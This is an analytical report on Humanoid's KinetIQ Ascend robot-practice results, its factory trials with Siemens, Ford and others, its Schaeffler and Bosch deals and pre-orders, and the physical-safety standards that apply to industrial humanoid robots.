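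In the earlier example of the gripper that takes 0.5 seconds to close, the arm starts to lift after 0.6 seconds, or 36 frames at 60 FPS. At 75 FPS, 36 frames take only 0.48 seconds, so the arm would start to lift before the gripper had closed. The policy has to learn to wait at least 38 frames before lifting at 75 FPS, and 45 at 90 FPS, while completing the rest of the movement faster.

Humanoid published the reward from one run that used this *speed curriculum*:

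| Speed | What happened |
|---|---|
| 60 FPS | The starting policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 |
| 75 FPS | The reward fell to about 0.4, then returned to its original level with practice |
| 90 FPS | The reward fell again and recovered with further practice |

By the end, the robot moved 1.5 times as fast as at the start, with about the same average reward. When Humanoid ran the starting policy directly at 90 FPS, it performed so badly that the company didn't think reinforcement learning could reliably improve it. The policy succeeded too rarely to learn much from its attempts. At 75 FPS, it still succeeded often enough to improve, and training at that speed gave it a better starting point for 90 FPS.

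People still have to choose when to raise the speed in the curriculum and by how much. Humanoid used the same curriculum for rings and totes, so the curriculum may not need much adjustment for each task. The company hasn't said how it decided that the policy was ready for the next step.

Humanoid doesn't explain how the starting speed of 60 FPS fits with its usual rate of 30 targets a second. The range it gave in February, 30 to 50 depending on the task, doesn't include 60 either.

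The likely explanation is that the ring-picking policy used demonstrations recorded at 60 frames a second and that 30 is the usual rate for other tasks. If the robot had instead been playing a 30 Hz policy at double speed, 90 FPS would be three times the speed of the demonstrations, and Humanoid says it was 1.5 times. The speed increases of 25% and 50% would be correct either way, but the length of a chunk would change. If the ring-picking policy also predicted 60 targets at a time, each chunk would cover one second at 60 FPS and two-thirds of a second at 90, leaving less time in reserve if a prediction arrived late.

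## What three to five days of robot practice achieved

Humanoid tested KinetIQ Ascend on three jobs: moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, handing bottles of water to a person, and lifting totes off a table. Each run started with a policy trained on teleoperated demonstrations, which the robot then practised for three to five days. Humanoid reported these changes:

| | Bearing rings | Bottle handover | Tote lifting |
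|---|---|---|---|
| Practice time | About 5 days | About 3 days | About 4 days |
| Successes per hour | 291 to 412 (up 42%) | Up 85% | 122 to 279 (up 129%) |
| Success rate | 60% to 67% of grasps | 80% to 98% of handovers | 77.6% to 98.9% of lifts |
| Average duration | 27.2 to 19.5 seconds per cycle | 35% shorter | 22.9 to 12.8 seconds per lift |

The success rates for rings and totes aren't comparable. The 67% for rings is the share of single grasps that worked, and a robot that misses a ring reaches into the bin again and can still finish the job. The other two rates cover whole attempts, including any second or third grasp.

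### Faster ring cycles with as many missed grasps

In one cycle of the ring task, the robot picks rings out of the bin, puts them on the conveyor and returns to its starting position. It completed about 132 cycles an hour before practice and about 185 afterwards, moving 2.2 rings per cycle in both cases. Nearly all of the 42% gain therefore came from shorter cycles.

By the end of the run, the robot was also working at 90 FPS instead of 60, or 1.5 times as fast. If every part of the cycle had sped up that much, a cycle would have taken 18.1 seconds, slightly less than the 19.5 Humanoid measured. The faster playback is therefore enough to explain the whole gain, and practice made it usable. Very slow cycles also became rarer during the run.

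About a third of the grasps still failed after practice. If each successful grasp lifted one ring, the robot made 485 attempts an hour and missed 194 before practice, and made 615 and missed 203 afterwards. It missed about as many grasps an hour as before, but each miss took less time. This may be good enough for a factory if the robot keeps up with the machine it is feeding, but Humanoid doesn't say how fast that machine would need it to work.

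### Handing over bottles and lifting totes

In the handover task, the robot had to find a bottle in a cluttered tote, grasp it and hand it to a person. Practice cut the failure rate from 20% to 2%. The higher success rate alone would have raised throughput by about 23%, and the shorter attempts alone by about 54%. These effects overlap because each attempt that ran out of time counted as 30 seconds in the average, so eliminating those attempts would shorten the average even if the robot moved no faster.

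In the tote run, the robot had to use both arms together to grip a tote placed at any angle on a table and lift it to chest height. Humanoid used the same training settings as before and the same speed curriculum as for the rings. The failure rate fell about twentyfold, from 22.4% to 1.1%.

The 279 totes an hour probably leaves out the time between attempts. If each lift took 12.8 seconds and the robot never paused, it would make 281 attempts an hour, and a 98.9% success rate would give 278 totes. The starting figure of 122 fits the same calculation. In a factory, the robot would also have to carry each tote, put it down and return for the next one, so this rate isn't comparable with the Erlangen target of 60 moves an hour.

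At the laboratory pace, a robot would attempt about 2,250 lifts in eight hours. At a success rate of 98.9%, about 25 would fail, or one every 19 minutes. A robot working at the slower Erlangen pace would fail about as often if it succeeded 95% of the time. At Humanoid's target of 99.9%, two or three lifts would fail in eight hours. The failure rate fell twentyfold in four days and would have to fall another elevenfold to reach that target.

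Humanoid's account of the results doesn't include the number of test attempts behind these rates. That number matters most when the success rate is near 100%. If a robot succeeds in 98 out of 100 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 93% to nearly 100%.

### How Humanoid measured the gains

A robot can get better or worse at a task even if its policy stays the same. For example, its gripper pads may wear down, the lighting may change, or someone may refill the bin with less tangled rings. To separate such changes from the effect of practice, Humanoid used a frozen copy of the starting policy in about 10% of the attempts and compared its results with those of the policy being trained over the same period. This is called *A/B testing*, and websites do it when they show two versions of a page to different visitors on the same day.

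In one run, practice made no real difference, although the practising policy's average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The frozen policy's reward rose just as much, because the task had become easier. Humanoid published this run as a warning, without explaining what had changed or how many other runs had ended the same way. In a successful run, the practising policy pulled ahead of the frozen one and the gap kept growing.

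Humanoid says it measured every reported gain against the frozen policy in this way, which makes the results considerably more credible than a comparison of the first and last day. The measurements are still noisy because so few attempts use the frozen policy. In a period with 1,000 attempts, only about 100 would use it, and a measured success rate of 80% could be off by eight percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to confirm a rise from 80% to 98%, but confirming the seven-point rise in ring grasps would take at least a few hundred attempts with the frozen policy.

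### Objects and movements the robots didn't practise

During the handover run, the robot practised only with bottles of water. Humanoid then tested it with cylindrical snack cans and small soft bags. Throughput rose by 40% for the cans and 13% for the bags, compared with 85% for the bottles.

A can is shaped much like a bottle, so a better way of grasping one should help with the other. A bag deforms when the fingers close, and Humanoid thinks grasping it successfully requires a strategy that the robot never got to practise. The starting policy also already handled bags well, which left less room for improvement.

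However, the demonstrations used to train the starting policy had already included the cans and bags. The test shows that practice with one object can improve the handling of other familiar objects, but not that the robot can pick up something it has never encountered.

Humanoid also checked whether practice had damaged the policy's existing abilities. Before the run, an operator could tell the robot which arm to use. The robot didn't practise following this instruction, but it still complied afterwards, even when the tote stood next to the other arm.

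In the ring task, the robot practised only picking, yet it also moved the rings to the conveyor at the higher speed. The slow gripper limits how fast the robot can grasp a ring, but once the fingers hold it, the arm can usually move faster without dropping it. The result is useful because a company can use scarce robot time to practise only the hardest part of a job.

### Whether more practice leads to 100%

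Humanoid believes more robot time and computing power will be enough to reach full reliability, without new methods. Its main evidence is that the reward curves from simulation and hardware matched for as long as the real run lasted. The simulated curve continued to 100%, so the company expects the real one to do the same.

The tote run gives a rough idea of how much more practice the robot might need. If failures kept falling by the same proportion each day, it would reach 99.9% success after about three more days. But progress may slow down. If each halving of failures required doubling the total practice, the robot would need about 44 days altogether. Humanoid compares its results to the progress of language models, which is more like the second case because each further reduction in error takes several times as much computation.

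One reason to expect the last failures to be harder to eliminate is that the robot has fewer of them to learn from. At a 98.9% success rate, a robot lifting totes around the clock at the laboratory pace would fail about 74 times a day. At 99.9%, it would fail about seven times, and each failure might have a different cause. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, so even rare failures come up often.

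A simulator also contains only the problems that engineers have put into it. A policy can succeed every time in a digital twin without ever being tested on a cracked tote, a dirty camera or a glove dropped in the bin. Some real failures may have causes other than the policy, such as a loose cable or a tote jammed against the next one, and further practice won't fix those.

Scoring errors also matter more as the success rate approaches 100%. Suppose the software that checks for success misjudges one attempt in 200. This would hardly affect a policy that fails 20% of the time. But a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts would have five scoring errors for every real failure, and training could start to reinforce the wrong movements.

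Finally, changes in conditions can affect performance. In the run that turned out to be a false alarm, the frozen policy's average reward moved by 0.15 without any training. The tote policy needs to gain only one percentage point to reach 99.9%, so a much smaller change could undo that gain. Continued practice might help the policy adapt, but a customer would probably notice the failures in the meantime.

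Humanoid might still reach 99.9% by adding robots to collect examples of rare failures faster, or by running the robot more slowly where reliability matters more than speed. The matching curves are good evidence that further practice will help, but much weaker evidence that it will gain the last percentage point.

The company's plans for customers are more cautious. Five weeks before the Ascend results came out, Sokolov gave targets for the first deployments, starting in late 2026, in an interview for *Humanoid partners with Bosch, Schaeffler to scale robot production* (Demaitre, 2026). The target was 95% for robots working on their own and 99% with a fallback, which Sokolov didn't describe. In later phases, the target for robots working on their own was 99.5% or more.

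### What the days leave out

The three to five days cover only the practice, from when a working policy starts practising to the end of the run. Humanoid had been working on ring picking for at least eight months by the time it published the results of the five-day run. In October 2025, it announced that an earlier prototype had picked bearing rings from a cluttered bin at a site of Schaeffler, a German manufacturer of bearings and other machine parts. To prepare for that trial, the company had built a physical copy of the workstation, recorded teleoperated demonstrations and used them to fine-tune a pre-trained VLA. In February 2026, Humanoid described speeding up a policy for the same kind of task.

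That doesn't mean the skill took eight months to teach. The company changed robots in between, and its engineers were developing the training method along with the skill. A later task could benefit from all that work. The table shows what a new task would need, with the times that Humanoid has made public:

| Stage | Published time | Part of the 3–5 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the general model | None | No |
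| Building or copying the workstation | None | No |
| Recording demonstrations and training on them | 1–2 working days for the recording | No |
| Defining success and automating the check | None | No |
| Practising on the robot | 3–5 days | Yes |
| Confirming the final success rate | None | No |

The estimate of demonstration time comes from Sokolov, who told Demaitre that jobs such as box handling and bin picking typically require one to two working days of real-world data, combined with large-scale training in simulation. He was describing the company's usual process, not the three June runs.

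At the pace of the tote test, the 3,000 failure-free attempts needed to confirm a 99.9% success rate would take about 11 hours. The known times add up to roughly five to eight days for a new task, if the general model and the workstation are ready and everything works the first time. "Days" is a fair description in those conditions. However, the total doesn't allow for a run like the one in which practice achieved nothing, and none of the three runs reached 99.9%.

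A day of robot time is also longer than a working day. Five days of continuous operation is 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts. A company that ran its robot for one shift a day, five days a week, would need three weeks for the same practice. Several robots practising together could shorten the time needed, but Humanoid doesn't say how many it used.

Continuous practice also requires someone or something to reset the task after each attempt. In four days of nonstop practice, a robot could lift a tote between 15,000 and 27,000 times, depending on its speed. After each lift, the tote has to return to the table, preferably at a new angle. The robot may have put it back itself, or staff may have helped. In the handover task, each attempt ended when a person took the bottle, so three days of continuous practice would have required someone to be there throughout. Humanoid hasn't reported how many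 hours its staff spent on the runs.

The other half of the claim, "rather than months", is harder to check. Cannon contrasted practice with months of collecting data and tuning each skill by hand, but the company hasn't published how long any of these three tasks took with the older approach. The frozen policy shows only how the robots would have performed without further training. A fairer test would give two teams the same starting policy and the same five days, with one using KinetIQ Ascend and the other recording corrections and retraining. If the second team raised handover success from 80% to 95%, practice would still have done better, but by much less than the "months" comparison suggests.

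In all three runs, the robot could already do the task most of the time, or at least recover from its misses. Humanoid describes the process as starting with "a basic behavior" and refining it until it is ready to deploy. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a different method called RL-100, similarly compares robots to children who learn to walk with their parents' help and then get better on their own. The June runs correspond to the second stage. It would be more accurate to say that robots improved existing skills in days than that they learned complex ones.

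### Comparisons with human speed

Some later reports made the results sound stronger than they were. In September, Koetsier wrote in *34,000 Pre-Orders, $2.4 Billion Pipeline* that KinetIQ Ascend performed some tasks at 1.5 times human speed with a 99% success rate. Humanoid reported the 1.5 figure for the ring task, in which a third of the grasps failed, and the 99% figure for lifting totes. The tote run used the same speed curriculum, so it may also have ended at 1.5 times the original speed, but Humanoid doesn't say so.

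More importantly, the 1.5 figure is relative to teleoperated demonstrations, which are much slower than work done by hand. At 412 rings an hour, the robot moves one ring every 8.7 seconds, and a worker at the same bin could probably be faster. Humanoid hasn't published times for people doing any of the three tasks by hand.

Humanoid's own comparison is more modest. According to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid AI puts HMND 01 humanoid on wheels for industry*, which summarized a Forbes report in July, the company estimated that its robots were about 80% as fast and as successful as people on some of their main jobs, up from about 60%. It didn't name the jobs, and the estimate may predate the June results. If the estimate is still roughly right, the robots have got much closer to human performance but haven't generally passed it.

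Outside assessments are scarce. The Robot Report repeated the company's figures in July without comment from independent researchers. In September, humanoid.guide's *Humanoid claims 34,000 preorders for wheeled HMND 01* cautioned that Humanoid had supplied the figures for selected tasks, and that the Forbes article it summarized gave no independent benchmark, test protocol or long-term fleet data.

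As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated the experiments, and Humanoid doesn't appear to have published newer results for KinetIQ Ascend. An exact repeat would require the company's robots, its demonstrations and settings it hasn't published, such as the discount factor. Another team could still test the method on its own robots, compare it with a frozen policy and publish the number of attempts. Humanoid will probably have to repeat some of the tests too, because its next robot, Beta, is due to carry twice the load that Alpha does and may move slightly differently.

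## The Siemens factory test, other trials and the orders that followed

Before the June runs, Humanoid had tested Alpha Wheeled at several customers' sites, where the robot had to handle the customers' own containers. The best known of these trials was in Erlangen. It took place about five months before Humanoid published KinetIQ Ascend, so it's evidence of what the robot could do in a factory, not of how much several days of practice can improve a skill.

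### Two weeks in Erlangen

Logistics engineers call the robot's job in Erlangen *destacking*. The robot carried totes one at a time from a stack to a conveyor, where a worker would collect them, until the stack was gone. Each tote sat lower than the one before, and the totes came in two sizes, so replaying a single recorded movement wouldn't have worked. The Robot Report's *Humanoid and Siemens proof of concept shows the way to industrial deployments* (2026) describes the robot as a mobile manipulator, the usual industry term for robot arms on a moving base.

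Humanoid first rehearsed on a copy of the station, where its engineers could fix mistakes without holding up production, and then took the robot to the factory for two weeks. Siemens considers the Erlangen plant its "customer zero", meaning it tests technology there before offering it to customers (The Next Web, *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant*, 2026).

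Siemens had its own reasons to publicize a success. In April, it presented its Xcelerator software as the link between robots like this one and the rest of a factory. It also supplies software to UBTech, a Chinese company that aims to build more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, according to Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026).

The exact dates of the trial are uncertain. The Next Web put the two weeks in January 2026, but the companies announced on 15 January that the trial was finished. Two full weeks in January would have had to start on New Year's Day, so it probably began in 2025. The April announcement repeated figures from January and didn't describe a second test. *Industry Signals*, which Siemens published a day before that announcement, cited the January release for the same results.

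The companies published their targets and said the robot had met all of them, but they didn't publish the exact results. The robot may have done better than these figures:

| Measure | Published figure | Repeated in April? |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 60 tote moves an hour | Yes |
| Tote sizes | Two | No |
| Continuous autonomous work | More than 30 minutes | No |
| Uptime | More than 8 hours | Yes |
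| Overall success rate | Above 90% | No |
| Autonomous success rate | Above 90% | Yes |

### Eight hours of uptime

The Next Web's headline presented the uptime figure as an eight-hour shift, and the article described "over eight hours of autonomous tote-handling". The published figures don't support that.

Uptime usually means the time during which a machine is switched on and able to work. It can include waiting and continue after somebody has cleared a fault. Siemens and Humanoid didn't define the term, but they listed continuous autonomous work separately, at more than 30 minutes. They would hardly have reported that as an achievement if the robot had worked unaided for eight hours. By April they had dropped the 30-minute figure, which made it easier to misread the eight hours as unaided work.

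The battery is another reason for doubt. Humanoid lists a four-hour running time for Alpha Wheeled, so eight hours of uptime probably included charging or a battery change.

The companies also gave an "overall" and an "autonomous" success rate without explaining the difference. The overall rate probably includes moves that a person helped to complete during the trial.

Even the 30 minutes may have included some failures. At 60 moves an hour, the robot would make 30 moves in that time. With a 90% success rate, the chance of 30 successes in a row is about 4%. For a 50% chance, the success rate would have to be nearly 98%. Either the robot succeeded much more often than 90% of the time, or "continuous" work included failed moves that it could retry by itself.

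### What the Erlangen figures mean for a shift

At 60 moves an hour and a 90% success rate, the robot would fail 48 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 10 minutes. This is the worst case, because the companies reported only that the rate was above 90%.

The time lost to a failure depends on whether the robot can recover by itself. If it misses its grip and tries again, it loses a few seconds. If a worker has to spend two minutes fixing each failure, 48 failures would take up more than an hour and a half of that person's shift. The companies haven't said how many of the failures needed a person.

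They also haven't published the pace of a human worker at the same station, so the trial doesn't show whether the robot could keep up with one. Humanoid's robots had probably become faster since the company's first proof of concept. In July 2025, Kolpakova told Nugent that the first proof of concept had been "super long", and acted out a robot moving very slowly.

The 279 totes an hour in the June test counted only lifts, while the 60 an hour in Erlangen were complete moves, so faster lifting alone would make a limited difference there. In June, practice cut the average lift from 22.9 seconds to 12.8. The same saving in Erlangen would shorten a one-minute move to about 50 seconds and raise throughput from 60 to 72 moves an hour. Much higher throughput would also require faster driving and placing.

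Neither announcement mentions trial and error on the real robot, and the January one doesn't mention KinetIQ, which Humanoid introduced three weeks later. The robot probably learned its handling skills mainly from demonstrations, perhaps with some training in simulation. Siemens and Humanoid said they were open to adding tasks and robots, but Siemens doesn't appear to have placed an order since.

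### Ford, Martur Fompak and Bosch

Humanoid had completed two proofs of concept by July 2025 and six by early January 2026, with three more trials under way. It has published a speed and a success rate for only two of the four trials in this table:

| Customer | Job | Speed | Success rate | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Erlangen | Totes from a stack to a conveyor | 60 moves an hour | Above 90% | Over 30 minutes of continuous work |
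| Ford, Cologne | Totes between workstations | 83 picks an hour | 97% | One hour without interruption |
| Martur Fompak, with SAP | Boxes from a pallet to a trolley | Not published | Not published | Three tote types |
| Bosch, Bühl | Boxes from a conveyor to a trolley | Not published | Not published | Five box sizes |

The Ford trial has the best figures. Humanoid (2026) announced it on 20 January, five days after the Siemens one. The robot moved 8 kg totes for *kitting*, in which workers gather the parts for an assembly job in advance. It made 83 picks an hour against a target of 50, with a 97% success rate, and ran for twice as long as planned. At those rates, it would fail about 20 times in an eight-hour shift.

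However, the on-site part was a demonstration at Ford's innovation centre, not work on a production line. Humanoid qualified the 97% with "given the particular conditions" of the trial, but didn't describe those conditions. In a second task, the robot used both arms to take a thin sheet-metal car part from a shelf and place it on a table. This is difficult because the part is large and can bend. Humanoid gave no figures for this second task.

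The Ford trial is also the only one with a published figure for training data. Humanoid recorded one hour of data on the robot, which it said was enough because its model had already learned from large datasets collected on other robots and in other places. At the pace the robot later reached, an hour would contain about 83 picks, and a person steering the robot would probably manage fewer. That is a very small number of demonstrations for a 97% success rate, and it supports the claim that Humanoid can teach a familiar kind of job quickly. But the hour doesn't include the time Humanoid spent developing and testing the skill in its own laboratory before going to Cologne, and the company hasn't said how long that took.

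The trial with Martur Fompak, an automotive supplier, gives a better idea of the total time. In January and February 2026, Humanoid built a copy of the workstation, tested the robot in-house, prepared the site, and then set up, trained and adjusted the system there. The company didn't give exact dates, so the whole project may have taken anywhere from a few weeks to two months, but it clearly took longer than the three to five days of practice in the June runs.

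Part of the work was connecting the robot to the company's software. SAP's warehouse system, which tracks stock and orders, sent tasks to the robot over the internet through SAP's AI assistant, Joule. The robot then drove to the right pallet, took a box and delivered it to a trolley. Humanoid said this was the first time a customer's business software had controlled its robot in live production. This connection could save time at later sites because many companies use the same SAP software, so Humanoid wouldn't have to build a separate control system for each. The company described the results as "strong and successful" but didn't say how many boxes the robot delivered or dropped. In March, it was preparing another phase at the site.

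Bosch tested the robots in March 2026 at its plant in Bühl, in the Black Forest. They had to take boxes of different sizes and weights from conveyors and put them on a trolley. The goals were to develop better scanning and handling, work with several conveyors and show that the system could adapt to changing conditions. Humanoid said the trial had met its objectives but didn't publish a speed or success rate.

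The Ford and Martur Fompak trials used loads of up to 8 kg, about half the 15 kg payload Humanoid lists for Alpha Wheeled. humanoid.guide puts the limit lower, at about 10 kg split evenly between the arms, and reports that Beta should double it. A robot limited to 10 kg would have to leave many of a factory's heavier containers to people, and moving these is often the work a company most wants to automate.

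The earlier Schaeffler trial, in which a prototype picked bearing rings from a bin, led to further tests with boxes. Sokolov called the results "strong" when the two companies signed their later agreement, but gave no figures. Since Humanoid chooses which numbers to release, the Siemens and Ford results are probably among its better ones.

### What Schaeffler has agreed to

Schaeffler has made by far the largest public commitment of the companies in these trials. In January 2026, it planned to bring in hundreds of Humanoid's robots over five years. On 13 May, Humanoid announced a binding agreement with a target of a "four-digit number" of wheeled robots at Schaeffler's plants by 2032. SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) puts the number at 1,000 to 2,000.

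The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. In Herzogenaurach, the robots will continue to handle boxes, but in live production. In Schweinfurt, Schaeffler will spend three months on demonstrations and on connecting the robots to its systems, then three months testing on site whether they can run continuously and reliably.

Schaeffler has already tried the robots more than once, and it still plans six months of testing at a new plant. In January, the companies said they would check how the robots performed, how often they were available for work, how easily staff could service them, and whether they met Schaeffler's safety, IT and security requirements. Most of the six months is for checks like these rather than for teaching the robots movements, so faster training would shorten only part of the testing.

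Humanoid called the agreement binding but hasn't said how many robots Schaeffler must take if the first phase goes badly. The companies will assess the results before expanding, and they want to add more delicate jobs later, such as assembly and packaging. Schaeffler will pay for the robots as a service, which includes maintenance, software updates and round-the-clock support. This makes it easier for a customer to start with a few robots and probably leaves Humanoid with much of the cost when the robots break down.

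Schaeffler also makes *actuators*, the motor units that move a robot's joints. Under the same agreement, it will supply more than half of the joint actuators for Humanoid's wheeled robots through 2031, and Humanoid expects to buy at least a million. Alpha Wheeled has 29 degrees of freedom. If each needs one actuator, a million would be enough for about 34,500 robots if Schaeffler supplied every actuator, or about 69,000 if it supplied half. Schaeffler's own 1,000 to 2,000 robots would need at most 58,000 actuators, so the forecast depends almost entirely on Humanoid selling robots to other customers.

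This gives Schaeffler a reason to support humanoid robots that has little to do with how well they pick up boxes, and it has made similar deals with Humanoid's competitors. It plans to use at least 1,000 robots from the Swiss company Hexagon Robotics within seven years (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and also supplies it with actuators. heise online's *Schaeffler deploys humanoid robots from Neura Robotics and supplies parts* describes a third partnership, in which Schaeffler will deploy a "medium four-digit number" of robots from the German company Neura by 2035. Schaeffler seems confident that factories will use humanoids, but it isn't relying on Humanoid to build them.

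### Production at Bosch

Humanoid plans to leave mass production of its robots to other companies. On 21 May, it announced that Bosch would manufacture them for the European market and advise on making them cheaper to build and easier to repair. Bosch confirmed in August that production would start in Bühl in 2027 but didn't say how many robots it would build or how many people would work on them, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bosch startet 2027 Produktion von Robotern im Schwarzwald* (2026). Bosch has not built robots of this kind before, and it may later also supply motors and sensors for them.

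Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ab August 2027* (2026) gives August 2027 as the start of production and several hundred robots as the initial volume. Белкин's *Bosch начнет серийное производство гуманоидных роботов* (2026), a Russian summary of a German newspaper report, attributes both details to Humanoid and adds that the robots built in Bühl will be Gamma, the generation after Beta.

The mass-produced robots will therefore be two generations newer than the one Siemens tested. Gamma will presumably be better than Alpha, but a new arm or gripper can also change how a trained skill works. Humanoid will have to show that skills taught on one generation transfer to the next without much retraining.

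### What the 34,000 pre-orders mean

Humanoid reported 20,500 pre-orders in early January 2026. By 13 May, the day of the Schaeffler announcement, Sokolov was citing about 34,000. All are non-binding, and humanoid.guide quotes Sokolov as saying they "are not committed orders" but strong signs of interest.

Nugent reported that in July 2025 Humanoid had a non-binding agreement with one international company for *up to* 2,000 robots. If other agreements have the same wording, the total is the most robots that customers might take, rather than the number they expect to need.

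At that time, Humanoid aimed to have 1,000 binding orders and at least 5,000 non-binding ones by the end of 2025. It received about four times as many non-binding pre-orders as planned, but it doesn't appear to have announced any large binding order until the Schaeffler agreement, more than four months after the deadline.

The reported value of the pre-orders, $2.4 billion, is also unclear. Reuters (2026) reported in May that Sokolov had described it as future *annual recurring revenue*, the amount subscribers would pay each year. humanoid.guide describes it as a commercial pipeline, which could mean the total value of possible sales. Divided by 34,000 robots, it comes to about $70,600 each, which could be a one-time purchase price or an annual fee. An annual fee of that size would be about $34 an hour for a robot that works one eight-hour shift, five days a week, and half that for two shifts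 a day.

Humanoid sells its robots outright or by subscription, and aims for a robot to pay for itself in about a year. Its service is expected to include remote operators who can take over when a robot gets stuck. That would make robots useful before they reach 99.9% reliability, but the operators' wages add to the cost. A robot that fails every 10 minutes needs far more of their time than one that fails twice a shift.

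Sokolov told Reuters that Humanoid planned to deliver the pre-ordered robots over the next three years, by about the middle of 2029. If Bosch builds 500 in 2027, Humanoid would need another 33,500 in the following year and a half. The company is aiming for 150,000 robots from several manufacturers in 2030, 300 times as many as in 2027. The website humanoid.guide calls this target "exceptionally aggressive" given the small start. Humanoid would need reliable robots, firm orders and a much larger supply of parts in quick succession.

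### Investors who are also customers

In May, Sokolov told Reuters that Humanoid had no outside investors and that he had put in about $100 million himself. Ten weeks later, the company announced its $152 million funding round, which brought the total to $270 million. Schaeffler and Bosch took part, according to Reuters' *Robotics startup Humanoid raises $152 million Series A round*. Humanoid plans to spend the money on its next generation of robots, KinetIQ, its first commercial deployments and starting mass production.

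Humanoid's largest announced customer and its manufacturer are now shareholders. Both tested the robots before they invested, so their investments are a better sign of confidence than a non-binding pre-order. But they benefit if the company's value rises, and Schaeffler earns money from every actuator it sells. An order from a large company with no stake in Humanoid would be stronger evidence that the robots are worth their price.

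### Whether the Beta robots have arrived

Humanoid said in July that it would begin placing Beta robots with customers in the fourth quarter of 2026. As of early December, neither Humanoid nor Schaeffler appears to have announced a delivery. The robots aren't late yet, because the first phase at Schaeffler is due to begin this month and Humanoid promised only that the first systems would be running before the end of the year. The plan is slightly ahead of the company's earlier one. Kolpakova told Nugent in 2025 that it hoped to have its first commercial robot with an industrial customer in early 2027.

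A delivery in December would only start the testing at Schaeffler. In January, Humanoid described this stage as a way to check the robots' performance before offering them more widely. The first phase ends in June 2027, two months before Bosch is due to start production, which leaves little time to fix any problem that requires a hardware change.

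## Physical safety and learning after delivery

Humanoid wants its robots to keep practising after they reach customers. A bad attempt in a laboratory mostly endangers the robot, but in a factory it could also injure a worker standing nearby.

### Why practice is hard on a robot

A robot learning by trial and error has to try unchecked movements, some of which are bad. The ring-picking run lasted about 120 hours, which at the robot's pace would allow roughly 60,000 grasps. If one grasp in 1,000 drove the gripper hard into the bin, the robot would have 60 heavy collisions in five days. Collisions are worse at higher speed because an arm moving 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times the kinetic energy. Humanoid describes collisions and large forces as routine in this kind of work, even before the robot starts experimenting.

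The first protection is the compliant control layer, which lets the arm give way when it hits something. This works only while the joints have room to move. Once a joint reaches the end of its travel, the force goes straight into the robot's structure.

Engineers could make the arm stiffer so that it moves less on contact and reaches the end of its travel less often, but it would also push back harder. If the controller acts like a spring of 500 newtons per metre and the hand's target is 5 cm inside a shelf, the hand presses on the shelf with 25 newtons. At 2,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 100. Engineers would also have to set the stiffness separately for each task, and those settings would protect only against the collisions they anticipate.

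Humanoid therefore added a separate safeguard. The robot stops as soon as the force at its wrist passes a threshold. It then replays its recent commands in reverse, which quickly pulls the arm back. The path is probably clear because the arm has just come that way, unless something has moved in behind it.

Humanoid hasn't published the threshold. It can't be very low for heavy work, because a 15 kg load held in two hands pulls down on each with about 74 newtons, and lifting it quickly takes more force.

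### How the stop teaches the robot to use less force

When the stop triggers during practice, the attempt ends and the robot cannot earn the success reward. In the earlier ring example, where the critic predicted a reward of 0.70, a slip had an advantage of about −0.16. If the robot hits the bin and stops instead, no further reward follows, so the advantage is −0.70. Training therefore discourages the collision more than four times as strongly as the slip. Humanoid reports that the stop triggered less and less often during a run.

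However, the robot only learns to stay below the threshold. Pressing at 99% of the limit carries no penalty if the attempt succeeds. Missed grasps are penalized, so a policy that was likely to miss many more times could even score better by hitting the bin and ending the attempt. The falling number of stops suggests that this didn't happen, but an explicit penalty for each stop would rule it out more reliably.

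### What protects the people nearby

Humanoid presents these safeguards as protection for the hardware. They may also make an accident less severe, but a force that a gripper survives could still injure a person's hand, and the stop works only after contact. A wrist sensor also can't measure a blow from the elbow or the base. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the 300 kg Alpha Wheeled has as much kinetic energy as a 75 kg person running at 4 m/s. Protecting people means preventing the collision, either with a fence or with sensors that detect a person in time for the robot to stop.

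Little is known about how Humanoid and its customers protected people near the robots in the trials. Siemens described the robot in Erlangen as placing containers "for human operators", and The Next Web reported that it worked alongside people in live production. Siemens and Humanoid don't appear to have said whether they used fences, laser scanners, a lower speed or a minimum distance. The conveyor may have kept the robot and the worker apart.

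Other companies still separate humanoids from workers. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* gives the example of Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that Amazon has tested in its warehouses. Digit has all-round vision and laser sensors, but it has to work in partly separated areas because of safety concerns. Separation is impossible for Humanoid's bottle handover because the person has to reach for the robot's hand.

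### Standards for robots that move around

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards that manufacturers use to show that their machines are safe. Its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers the robot and its installation. According to ISO's proposal for a newer standard, it doesn't cover the risks that arise when a robot moves around. Several other standards are meant to fill the gaps:

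| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft |
| Separate ISO project | Industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance | Working draft |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition published, replacement in final draft |

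Robots that balance need their own standard because the usual emergency stop can make them more dangerous. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, suddenly braking a humanoid's joints turns it into an inverted pendulum, which falls over uncontrollably. Alpha Bipedal weighs 90 kg and could fall on a worker who pressed the stop button while standing next to it.

In June 2026, the ISO committee was still reviewing its draft of ISO 25785-1, and there is no sign that the draft has advanced since. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) shows that a European version is also in preparation, but the European Union hasn't yet listed it as a *harmonised standard*. A manufacturer that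 follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, Humanoid itself would have to do more to demonstrate that Alpha Bipedal is safe.

Alpha Wheeled is in a better position because it stays upright without power. ISO 10218 covers much of what its arms do, and ISO's working draft should eventually cover industrial robots that drive around. Handing goods to shoppers would be a service job, and ISO says the final draft of ISO 13482 sets conditions for physical contact in that kind of work.

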